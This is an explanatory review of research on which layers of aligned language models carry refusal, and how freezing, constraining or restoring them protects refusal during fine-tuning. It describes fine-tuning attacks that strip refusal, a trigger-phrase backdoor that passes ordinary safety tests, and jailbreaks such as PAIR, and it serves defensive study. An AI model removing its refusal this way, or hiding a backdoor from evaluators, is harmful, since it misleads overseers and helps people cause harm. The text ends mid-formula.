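# Safety-critical layers in language models, and how freezing, constraining or restoring them protects refusal during fine-tuning

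## Why fine-tuning weakens refusal, and why layers became a target for protection

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. The result is called an aligned model. Many companies and individuals train an aligned model a little more on their own examples, so that it answers like their help desk or writes their kind of code. This last step, called fine-tuning, can weaken or remove the model's refusal, sometimes even when the examples contain nothing harmful.

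One family of defences assumes that refusal depends mainly on a few consecutive layers. If so, a developer could protect those layers and let fine-tuning change the rest of the model.

### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Nearly all language models use the transformer design, which passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The small model gemma-2b-it has 18 layers, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 and Qwen2.5-14B has 48. Layers are numbered from 0, and a band includes both of its endpoints, so [6, 12] contains seven layers.

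Every layer has two parts. The attention part lets the vector at one position take in information from the positions before it. In the question "How do I kill a frozen process?", attention is what lets the vector for "process" pick up that the word "kill" came earlier. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector that came in; each adds something to it. With $h_i$ for the vector that enters layer $i$, the formula that Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, give for a layer splits into two steps:

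$$a_i = h_i + \mathrm{ATTN}_i(h_i)$$

$$h_{i+1} = a_i + \mathrm{FFN}_i(a_i)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer takes the total so far as its input, so a change in what layer 5 adds changes the input to every later layer. A layer can therefore behave differently after fine-tuning even if its own weights have not changed.

The model picks its next token from the vector at the last position, after the last layer. Li and colleagues put every question into the same template, which always ends with a colon, and point out that the vector at the last position therefore starts out identical for harmful and harmless questions. By the last layer, it leads to "I cannot" for a harmful question and to an answer for a harmless one, so the difference must arise somewhere in the layers in between.

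### What fine-tuning changes

The attention and feed-forward parts consist of large tables of numbers, the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for an update $\Delta\theta$ to the aligned model's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

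Here $u_i$ is the question in the $i$-th of $m$ training examples, $a_i$ is the answer the trainer wants, and $s_i$ is the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question. Training moves the weights in small steps that make the wanted answers more probable. The formula has no term for refusal, so an update that improves the help-desk answers scores the same whether it destroys refusal or leaves it intact.

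Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$, it learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the model computes with $W + BA$. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this sort typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters. Training so few parameters takes less compute, which makes these methods popular.

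### How few examples it takes

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and tested each on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5, the most harmful rating.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
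| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five steps on Llama-2. The "obedient agent" examples contained no harmful content, and none of the moderation tools tested flagged them. They taught the model a new name and a habit of opening each answer with a promise to obey.

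Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage to refusal, but the damage was not negligible. A higher learning rate (larger steps) and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) generally made it worse.

Fine-tuning on harmful data still weakens refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports that rank-16 LoRA fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples cut explicit refusal from above 90% to 6% or less in six open models released in 2024.

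Recent evidence on harmless data is more mixed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse. It rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes over a set of maths problems, and to 28.5% after five passes over database code. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report rates of up to 85.7% after only 100 harmless examples. Their checkpoints were aligned by supervised training or by DPO, a method that learns from preferred answers, so the figure may not apply to commercial models with heavier safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models on five harmless datasets and found that safety generally dropped in the first two passes and then recovered. Both of their 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they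 started. How much a harmless dataset weakens refusal seems to depend on the model, the task and when training stops.

### Competing explanations, and the turn to layers

Researchers have not settled why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier alignment as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects later proposals, including that alignment affects little beyond the first few tokens of an answer and that a model tends to revert to what it learned in its much longer original training.

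Zhang and colleagues explain the conflict between helpfulness and safety by comparing gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. The gradients that preserve safety lie in a few directions, and gradients from ordinary tasks often point partly against them. On this account, long training on any task gradually moves the weights out of the region where the model refuses.

Guo and colleagues tested the conflict explanation by choosing harmless examples with strong conflict, with weak conflict, and at random. All three selections damaged refusal to a similar degree, so conflict can hardly be the main cause in their setting. When they decoded the residual stream layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers of the damaged model, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut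 the rate of harmful answers by 50% without changing the weights. This fits the view that the model still represents the request as harmful but no longer connects this to a refusal.

These accounts disagree about the mechanism, but several hold that refusal depends on a small part of the model, which one could protect. Freezing individual neurons had already failed to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal. Li and colleagues turned to whole layers instead. They scaled layers and counted refusals, and reported that refusal depends most on a band of layers in the middle of the network. A band of layers is also easy to freeze, because a training program can skip the weights of chosen layers with a few lines of code.

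### Who would use such a defence

The simplest case is an honest developer who downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on her own data and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. She might weaken refusal by accident, either because a harmless dataset erodes it or because a few bad examples slipped into her data. She controls the whole training run and has every reason to apply the protection.

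A provider that fine-tunes models for customers faces a harder problem. Customers upload their own data through an API (a programming interface) but have no access to the weights. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered or planned this service, and warned that it brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Some customers may want to remove refusal. Li and colleagues assume that such a customer does not know which layers the provider protects, and that a content filter stops openly harmful data. Both assumptions are open to doubt. In 2023 OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues gave it, and Lee and colleagues test an attacker who knows what the defender has frozen.

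Protecting layers during or after fine-tuning doesn't stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove refusal, because they can run ordinary fine-tuning without the defence. Researchers who try to stop such a person work on the alignment stage, before the weights leave the developer.

### Four kinds of training data

Experiments on layer protection use four kinds of data, which Li and colleagues adapted from the earlier attacks.

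Normal data consists of ordinary questions and answers, such as a question about compound interest followed by an explanation. Li and colleagues used 1,000 of these examples from a general conversation dataset that contains a good deal of finance.

Implicit data pairs harmless questions with answers that all open by agreeing, with words such as "Sure, the answer is". Fine-tuning on these answers trains the model to start by agreeing, which it can then also do with requests that it should refuse. The implicit set had 4,000 examples.

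In backdoor data, the agreeable opening appears only when the question contains a trigger phrase, in this case "Tell me". Half of the 3,000 examples had the trigger and half were normal. This is milder than the backdoor that Qi and colleagues built. Their data paired harmful questions with harmful answers when three nonsense words followed the question, and with refusals when they didn't. The resulting model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful instructions without the three words and 63.3% with them, so it would have passed a safety test that used ordinary questions.

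Mixed data combines normal examples with openly harmful ones. Li and colleagues added 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to a base of 1,000 normal ones. The number of harmful examples matters a great deal.

### Measuring refusal

The harmful rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Li and colleagues use 520 requests, so a model that complies with 26 of them has a harmful rate of 5%.

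The harmful score measures how harmful the replies are on average. GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 to 5. For the request "How do I forge a prescription?", a plain refusal would get 1, general remarks about how pharmacies check prescriptions would get about 2, and complete working instructions would get 5. The "harmfulness rate" of Qi and colleagues, in the table above, counts only replies rated 5. It is therefore stricter than the similarly named harmful rate, and the two are not comparable.

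Both measures count any harmless reply as a success, which can mislead. A model that answers the request about prescriptions with a definition of the word "prescription" is harmless but hasn't refused. Lee and colleagues therefore count coherent refusals. A reply must match an explicit pattern of refusal, as "I can't help with forging a prescription" does, and must also be fluent, which rules out replies like "cannot cannot the request the". They check fluency through perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model. Over 91,090 replies to harmful requests, their refusal check and Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, disagreed on about one in ten, mostly replies that were safe but weren't refusals. Llama Guard can also wrongly rate replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions until it answered harmful requests with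 a single letter, and Llama Guard rated many of those letters unsafe.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these measures. Measuring over-refusal detects this problem. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, typically ones with a dangerous-sounding word, such as a request to explain how to shoot a portrait in low light.

### What to do with a band once it has a location

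If a method has identified the band of safety-critical layers, a defender can handle the update that fine-tuning makes to their weights in three ways.

- Freeze the band, so that its update stays at zero while the other layers learn. This is Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), the method of Li and colleagues.
- Limit the change, by letting the protected layers learn only a little or only in directions that appear harmless to refusal.
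- Restore the band, by fine-tuning without restrictions and afterwards shrinking, correcting or replacing the update in the chosen layers.

Freezing or constraining layers requires control over the training run, but restoring them requires only the original and fine-tuned weights. Someone who receives a model after fine-tuning has weakened its refusal can therefore still restore its layers.

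## Finding the band by scaling layers and counting refusals

Li and colleagues use two stages to find the band of layers to protect. They first compare how a model processes harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a rough range of layers. They then strengthen or weaken the layers in that range and count how many harmless prompts the model refuses, which gives the band's exact endpoints. They ran this procedure on four aligned models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

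### Comparing prompts layer by layer

The comparison needs 100 normal questions and 100 malicious ones, all in the same template. The researcher runs each prompt through the model once, without generating a reply, and records each layer's output vector at the last position. Let $v_n^k$ be the output vector of layer $k$ for a normal question $n$, and $v_m^k$ the output vector for a malicious question $m$.

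Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Li and colleagues compared pairs of normal questions, pairs of malicious questions, and pairs with one of each. For each type, they drew random pairs 500 times and averaged the cosine similarity at every layer. The questions in mixed pairs ended up furthest apart. Those in malicious pairs stayed close throughout, which is consistent with aligned models opening almost every refusal with the same few words.

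Cosines are awkward to subtract from one another, because the same difference can stand for very different angles. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 widens the angle by 3.4 degrees, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 widens it by only 0.7. Li and colleagues therefore convert to angles before they compare the mixed pairs with the normal ones. The mean angular gap at layer $k$ is

$$g_k=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r}\Big[\angle\big(v_{n_t}^k,v_{m_t}^k\big)-\angle\big(v_{n_t}^k,v_{n'_t}^k\big)\Big],\qquad \angle(u,v)=\arccos\big(\cos(u,v)\big)$$

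Here $n_t$ and $n'_t$ are the two normal questions in draw $t$, $m_t$ is the malicious one, and $r$ is 500. (Li and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.)

In all four aligned models, the gap stays near zero for the first several layers, then opens, grows quickly and levels off. The layer where it opens gives a provisional lower bound $i$, and the layer where it first levels off gives a provisional upper bound $j$. Li and colleagues advise starting with a narrower range when in doubt. When they repeated the comparison with each model's own chat template, the gap opened and levelled off in mostly the same layers.

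This range is a first estimate, because a cosine reduces thousands of numbers to one and averaging over 500 pairs blurs the point where the curve turns. The second stage looks for the edges by scaling layers and counting how often the model refuses.

### Why harmless prompts make the better gauge

The second stage multiplies the weights in a band by a constant, $\alpha$. Larger weights increase what a layer adds to the residual stream relative to what other layers add. This increase can be greater than $\alpha$ itself. Attention, for example, passes information through two weight matrices in a row, so multiplying both by 1.15 multiplies the result by about 1.32, even if the layer attends to the same words in the same proportions.

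If a band of layers matters for refusal, strengthening it should make the model refuse more. When Li and colleagues scaled layers [7,12] of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2, the number of harmful prompts it was willing to answer fell from 29 to 9. But an aligned model already refuses nearly all harmful prompts, so this number has little room to fall. Scaling layers [6,12] also left 9, so the test on harmful prompts did not show whether layer 6 belonged in the band.

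Li and colleagues therefore wrote 721 harmless prompts that contain a dangerous-sounding verb, such as "How to kill the process". Aligned models refuse some of these and answer others, so the count can rise or fall substantially. When they scaled the same two bands by the same factor, Llama-3 refused 283 prompts with [7,12] and 371 with [6,12], a difference of 88 that had not shown up on harmful prompts.

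This substitution assumes that over-refusal comes from the same layers as proper refusal. Li and colleagues argue that it does, because both result from safety training. The argument is plausible, but a layer that made the model more sensitive to alarming words would also raise the refusal count, even if it didn't help the model refuse harmful requests in neutral language.

### Choosing the scaling factor

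If $\alpha$ is too close to 1, the counts barely change. At 1.05, with the lower bound at 9, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 185, 184, 183 and 187 prompts as the upper bound moved from 13 to 16. These differences of one to four prompts are too small to support choosing any upper bound, including 16, which had the highest count.

If $\alpha$ is too far from 1, the model's output stops making sense. Li and colleagues scaled layers [7,12] of Llama-3 by 1.5 and asked it how to kill time. The original model suggested reading a book or watching a film, but the scaled one wrote about wanting to "shoot a smile" and then repeated nearly the same sentence over and over.

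To find a value in between, they start at 1 and move away from it in steps of 0.05. At each step they scale several neighbouring bands, count the refusals for each, and compute the standard deviation of the counts, stopping when it first reaches about 15 to 20. At 1.05, the standard deviation averaged 2.4 across the two Llama models. At 1.15, the five upper-bound counts for Llama-2 have a standard deviation of about 19.

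The factor can also be less than 1, which weakens the layers. This is useful when a model already refuses many of the harmless prompts. The researcher then looks for the band that produces the fewest refusals.

### The search on Llama-2-7b-chat

With a factor and a provisional range $[i,j]$, the search goes as follows:

1. Count the refusals of the unscaled model on the 721 prompts.
2. Hold the lower bound at $i$, scale the band with several different upper bounds around $j$, and keep the upper bound that gives the most refusals.
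3. Hold that upper bound, try several lower bounds in the same way, and again keep the one that gives the most refusals.

Without scaling, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 of the 721 prompts, or 23%. For the first search, Li and colleagues used a scaling factor of 1.15 and kept the band's lower bound at layer 9.

| Upper-bound search | Refusals | Lower-bound search | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| [9,12] | 187 | [8,14] | 263 |
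| [9,13] | 227 | [7,14] | 268 |
| **[9,14]** | **237** | **[6,14]** | **297** |
| [9,15] | 218 | [5,14] | 189 |
| [9,16] | 219 | [4,14] | 202 |

Adding layer 13 to the scaled band raised the number of refusals by 40, and adding layer 14 raised it by another 10. Adding layer 15 lowered it by 19, so the upper bound became 14. The band was then extended down from layer 9. Layers 8, 7 and 6 each raised the count, which reached 297, or 41% of the prompts. Adding layer 5 lowered it to 189, only 20 more than with the unscaled model. The resulting band is [6,14].

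The search takes little compute and no training. Aligned models open refusals with stock phrases, so the first four to eight tokens of a reply are enough to tell a refusal from an answer. Testing ten scaled bands and the unscaled model requires 7,931 of these short replies.

### The four bands

The same procedure gave these results for the four models:

| Model | Factor | Band | Layers in band | Share of all layers | Position, from input (0%) to output (100%) |
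|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.15 | [6,14] | 9 of 32 | 28% | 19% to 47% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.2 | [6,12] | 7 of 32 | 22% | 19% to 41% |
| gemma-2b-it | 1.1 | [6,11] | 6 of 18 | 33% | 33% to 67% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.8 | [11,15] | 5 of 32 | 16% | 34% to 50% |

The band lies in the middle of the network in gemma-2b-it but entirely in the first half in the three models with 32 layers, although Li and colleagues describe all the bands as lying in the middle. The bands for Llama-3 and Phi-3 share only layers 11 and 12, even though the two models have the same number of layers, so anyone who wants to protect a new model has to run the search again.

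Li and colleagues searched for the band in Phi-3 by scaling layers both down and up. The unscaled model refused 270 prompts. Scaling layers [11,15] by 0.8 cut this to 149, the lowest count among the bands they tried, and scaling the same band by 1.2 raised it to 368, the highest. Weakening and strengthening layers disturb a model in different ways, so finding the same band both ways supports the method, at least for this model.

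### What the layers before and after the band do

Based on these results, Li and colleagues propose that an aligned model processes a request in three stages. The layers before the band do preliminary processing of the sentence, the band detects whether the request is malicious, and the layers after it analyse the meaning in detail.

Part of the evidence comes from attention scores, which measure how much each layer draws on each word. Li and colleagues mapped them in Llama-2 and Phi-3 for questions such as "How to rob a bank" and "Who is the president of America". In the layers before the band, attention went mainly to words such as "how" and "the". Within the band it shifted gradually towards words that carry the meaning, and after the band it settled on the most important phrases. This fits the three stages, though attention scores don't show what a layer does with the information it takes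 in.

For the other piece of evidence, Li and colleagues copied layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the same positions in its base model, Llama-3-8B, and asked the resulting model 100 malicious questions. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and detail, not for harm. The average rose from 1.88 for the untouched base model to 3.19, which means the model had become better at answering harmful questions, and it showed no tendency to refuse. When they instead copied the first half of the aligned model, which contains the band, the average was 2.03.

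The transplant is good evidence that the second half of this model can't produce refusal on its own, but it doesn't establish that the band can. To show that, we would want to know how often the base model refused after receiving the first half of the aligned model, which a rating for coherence and detail doesn't measure. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer to showing it. It describes transplants between two matched pairs of base and aligned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the region around layers 8 to 11 stood out in both pairs. Those layer numbers fall inside both of the Llama bands that Li and colleagues found. The paper also says that safety alignment depends on interactions between blocks of layers, so testing one block at a time may give an incomplete picture.

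### Where the search can go wrong

The search sets the upper bound before the lower one and doesn't revisit it. In Llama-2, it set the upper bound to layer 14 while the lower bound was 9. Once the lower bound had moved to 6, the best upper bound might have been 13 or 15, but the search didn't test [6,13] or [6,15]. It scaled ten of the 528 possible bands in a 32-layer network. Repeating the two steps until neither bound moves could reduce the risk of missing a better band.

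The counts don't always rise and fall smoothly. Li and colleagues reason that adding a layer raises the count if the layer contributes to safety and lowers it otherwise, because an irrelevant layer dilutes the influence of the relevant ones. Llama-3 doesn't follow this rule. Extending [7,10] to include layer 11 lowered the count from 272 to 241, and adding layer 12 then raised it to 283. Extending [8,12] to include layer 7 lowered the count from 334 to 283, and adding layer 6 then raised it to 371. The rule would exclude layers 7 and 11, yet the final band [6,12] contains both. A search that ended at the first drop would have stopped at [7,10].

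Some of the margins are also small. Gemma-2b-it refused 407 prompts with layers [6,11] scaled and 404 with [5,11] scaled, so a slightly different set of 721 prompts could well have put layer 5 in the band.

Scaling a layer changes everything it does, not only its part in refusal. When layer 5 was added to Llama-2's band, the count fell from 297 to 189, although layers 6 to 14 were exactly as strong as before. It is hard to see how one extra layer could dilute the effect of nine others enough to remove 108 refusals. More likely, the stronger layer 5 changed the input to the later layers, and they no longer responded in the usual way. In that case, layer 5 may still matter to refusal, because the band may depend on what it does. The count can also fall because the model's output becomes incoherent, since a rambling reply that doesn't open with a refusal is counted the same way as an answer.

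Scaling can also raise refusals without making a model better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images as well as text. Multiplying the weights of vision layers 7 to 10 by 0.85 made it refuse every image in the test, safe or unsafe. A search that counted only refusals would rate those layers as extremely important for safety. Processing images differs from reading a prompt, so the same may not happen in the layers that Li and colleagues studied. Even so, a sound version of their search would also check that the model still answers plainly harmless questions.

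*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes a re-implementation of the search that counted refusals by keyword matching and with GPT-4 as a judge. It failed to reproduce the over-refusal evaluation, and its counts for Llama-3's upper bound didn't match the published ones. Differences in the exact prompts or in what was accepted as a refusal could explain the mismatch. Until someone reproduces the numbers, the band's exact endpoints deserve less confidence than its general region. A related method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scales one layer at a time from the 11th onwards and picks the 13th layer of Llama-3. That layer is at the band's upper edge or just beyond it, depending on whether the count starts from 1 or 0.

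### Do base models already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones?

Li and colleagues repeated the angular comparison on the base versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and gemma, but not Phi-3, because Microsoft hadn't released a base version. They found no gap at any layer in any of the three models. They concluded that base models can't distinguish malicious questions from normal ones, and that safety training creates the layers that do.

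They also considered whether the gap might reflect differences in topic and vocabulary between malicious and normal questions, rather than anything to do with safety. They argue that such differences should also produce a gap in the earliest layers and in base models, which read the same words, but no gap appears in either.

The reply about early layers is weak, because a comparison between questions about cooking and astronomy might also show no gap at first and a growing one later. Every prompt ends with the same colon, so information about the question has to reach the last position through attention, which takes several layers. The comparison with base models is much stronger evidence that the gap comes from safety training, but the lack of a gap in a base model doesn't prove that it can't tell the two kinds of question apart.

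Lee and colleagues tested that ability directly in October 2026 using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each number in a vector by a learned weight and add up the results to give a score. They trained the probes on the vector at the last position to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. The probes covered four depths in three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B) and in the aligned version of each. The base and aligned models received the same tokens, so only the models' weights differed.

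They measured the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(s_{\text{harmful}}>s_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three harmful prompts score 4, 6 and 9, and three harmless ones score 1, 3 and 5. There are nine ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to all six would leave it unchanged, although a filter that flagged every score above 5.5 would now flag all six prompts.

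The AUROC was between 0.907 and 0.944 in the base models and between 0.946 and 0.976 in the aligned models. At every depth, the aligned model's AUROC was higher than its base model's, but only by 0.026 to 0.043, so most of the separation was there before safety training.

Vocabulary accounts for some of this. Two popular datasets, AdvBench for harmful requests and Alpaca for harmless ones, differ so much in wording that a classifier given only the words separates them with an AUROC of 0.992. Lee and colleagues therefore took 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset, where such a classifier still reached 0.834 to 0.846. The base models' vectors separated these prompts better at every depth, by at least 0.061, so they contain more information about harmfulness than word counts do.

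This result and the missing gap can both be right, because the angle between two vectors depends on all of their thousands of numbers, whereas a probe can pick out the one direction that matters. For example, each vector could have 4,096 numbers and be the sum of three parts. The first part has length 100 and is the same for every prompt. The second has length 20 and varies randomly in direction from prompt to prompt. The third has length 0.33 and points one way for harmful prompts and the opposite way for harmless ones. The angular gap between mixed and normal pairs would then be less than a hundredth of a degree, far too small to see on a graph. A probe that used only the direction of the third part would still reach an AUROC of about 0.93, because the random part contributes only about 0.3 in any one direction. If safety training lengthened the third part to 20, the gap would grow to about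 12 degrees, while the AUROC could rise by no more than 0.07.

Something like this probably happens in real models, though the two groups used different prompts and base models, and the invented numbers are not estimates. If so, safety training takes a faint distinction between harmful and harmless requests that already exists in the base model and makes it large enough to change the reply, rather than teaching the model to recognise harmful requests from scratch. A probe can't show how much the base model uses this distinction, because information can be present in a vector without affecting what the model writes.

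Li and colleagues interpret the band as the place where the model recognises malicious requests. But the vector at the last position also determines the next word, and after a malicious request that word nearly always begins a stock refusal. The gap could therefore open where the model begins to prepare that refusal, after it has registered that the request is harmful. Lee and colleagues can't say how early the model registers harm, since the shallowest layer they probed in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 9.

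## Other ways to find the layers, and why they disagree

Other researchers have looked for safety-critical layers by deleting them, by scaling them one at a time, by searching for a weight change that undoes harmful training, and by copying the internal state of an intact model into a damaged one. These methods often identify different layers, even in the same model. In Llama-2-7b-chat, scaling identified layers 6 to 14, while deletion identified layers 4, 5 and 6. Li and colleagues write that the two results "differ entirely", although both include layer 6.

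### Deleting layers until the model stops refusing

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, delete consecutive layers and check whether the model then answers a harmful request. If they delete layers 4 to 6, the output of layer 3 goes straight into layer 7. For each harmful prompt, the search goes as follows:

1. Delete one layer. Layer 0 always stays, because the rest of the model depends on it too heavily.
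2. If the model still refuses, delete the next layer as well. Continue until the model gives a harmful answer or writes nonsense, or until half of its layers are gone.
3. If the answer was harmful, add one point to every deleted layer.
4. Start again from a different layer.

Suppose that with layer 4 deleted, a model still refuses to explain how to forge a prescription. It also refuses with layers 4 and 5 deleted, but explains it once layer 6 is deleted too. All three layers then gain a point, even if deleting layer 6 alone would have been enough. The layers with the most points over all prompts are labelled the safety layers.

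Across four models, early layers got most of the points and later layers got almost none. Zhao and colleagues studied two of the models further, keeping the top three layers in Llama-2-7B (4, 5 and 6) and the top five in Mistral-7B (2 to 6). (Their Llama-2 refused every plain harmful request, as the chat version does.) They chose how many layers to keep, so a longer list for Llama-2 might have overlapped more with [6,14].

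The search counts only answers that GPT-4 judges harmful, so removing layers doesn't raise the score if it just breaks the model. This makes the result more convincing than a drop in refusals alone. But Zhao and colleagues note that some early layers are crucial for understanding the prompt. Without them, a model might still follow a request but fail to detect what makes it harmful.

The Mistral result needs more caution. The model already answered 64.8% of plain harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues placed an instruction to answer safely before each prompt. Deleting layers 2 to 6 may have stopped the model from following this instruction, rather than removing refusal behavior learned in training.

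### Retraining the layers that deletion picks out

Zhao and colleagues developed layer-specific editing (LED) to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusal. LED retrains the safety layers together with layers 13 to 15, which deletion had not singled out. The training makes several late layers favour a refusal, instead of only the last one.

To choose the late layers, they convert each layer's vector into word probabilities, as if it were the model's final output. They then compare the word that began the harmful answer with the likeliest word at that layer:

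$$T_l=\frac{p_l(\text{harmful answer's word})}{\max_w p_l(w)}$$

If the harmful answer began with "Sure", and a layer gives "Sure" a probability of 0.4 and "Sorry" 0.6, the layer's score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Layers with an average score above 0.5 are chosen for editing, and in both models these were layers 29 to 31. After editing, Mistral answered none of the plain harmful requests, and the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak fell from 85% to 100% to an average of 11.3%.

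However, a further test casts doubt on whether deletion found the right layers. Zhao and colleagues edited single layers of Mistral and attacked the result with PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. PAIR succeeded 85.0% of the time before editing, 12.3% after an edit to layer 4, 19.0% after an edit to layer 13, and 78.4% after an edit to layer 26. Layer 13 was almost as good a place to add refusal as layer 4, although refusal had not appeared to depend on it. A layer where an edit can add refusal is therefore not necessarily one where the original training took effect.

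### Why deleting and strengthening layers give different answers

The clearest conflict in Llama-2 concerns layer 5. Li and colleagues left it out of the band because strengthening it lowered the refusal count, but the deletion search ranked it among the top three layers. This supports the suspicion that the band depends on layer 5's output, which deleting the layer would remove and strengthening it would distort.

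Layers 7 to 14 show the opposite pattern. Strengthening them raises refusals, but deletion tests rarely identify them. Redundancy may explain this. For example, if eight layers each contributed one unit towards refusal and the model refused whenever the total reached four, deleting three layers would leave five units, so the model would still refuse. Strengthening all eight by 15% would raise the total to 9.2, which could be enough to make the model refuse borderline prompts as well.

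The points can't confirm this, because a run of deletions that starts at layer 7 can produce either a refusal or nonsense, and both score zero points. A comparison of internal states is consistent with the idea that the early layers do preparatory processing. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful and normal prompts had similar states in layers 0 to 10 and clearly different ones from layer 11 onwards. Layers 4 to 6 would then affect refusal before the states for the two kinds of prompt differ much.

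### Scaling one layer at a time

The method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, called LARF, also counts refusals of harmless prompts with alarming verbs, but it scales a single layer instead of a band. It multiplies the layer's weights by $1+\alpha$ and then by $1-\alpha$, and counts the refusals each time, $c_l^+$ and $c_l^-$. The layer's score is

$$k_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^+(\alpha)-c_l^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

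If a model refuses 90 of the 110 prompts with a layer strengthened by 20%, and 16 with it weakened by 20%, the layer's score is the difference, 74, divided by 0.2, or 370. Layer 13 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a published score of 370, the highest in that model. Layer 13 also scored highest in Llama-3.1, with 310. The highest-scoring layers in the other models were layer 16 in Mistral-7B-v0.2, 21 in Phi-3-mini, 18 in Qwen2.5-7B and 25 in Qwen2. Mistral's and Phi-3's best layers scored only 140 and 150, so no single layer that LARF tested in those two models influences refusal as much as layer 13 does in the two Llamas.

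LARF tests only layers 11 and above, on the grounds that earlier layers play no part in safety. The paper bases this on Li and colleagues, but their band for Llama-3 is [6,12], so LARF skipped five of the band's seven layers. It also could not have picked layers 4 to 6 in any model. LARF's numbering for Llama-3 ends at layer 31, so it starts from 0, which puts layer 13 just above the band.

The result for Phi-3 is harder to explain. Li and colleagues put its band at [11,15]. LARF tested all five of those layers and still found layer 21 more influential than any of them. The layers in the band may matter mostly in combination, which a test of single layers would miss. Li and colleagues may also have overlooked layer 21, since none of the bands they scaled in Phi-3 went beyond layer 17. Scaling a band around layer 21 would help settle the matter.

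### Using one layer to filter training data

LARF uses the chosen layer to find harmless-looking training examples that weaken refusal. It takes 100 harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal and with a harmful answer. It then averages the layer's vectors at the end of the refusals to get $r_{\text{safe}}$, and at the end of the harmful answers to get $r_{\text{unsafe}}$. A training example with vector $r$ receives the score

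$$\cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

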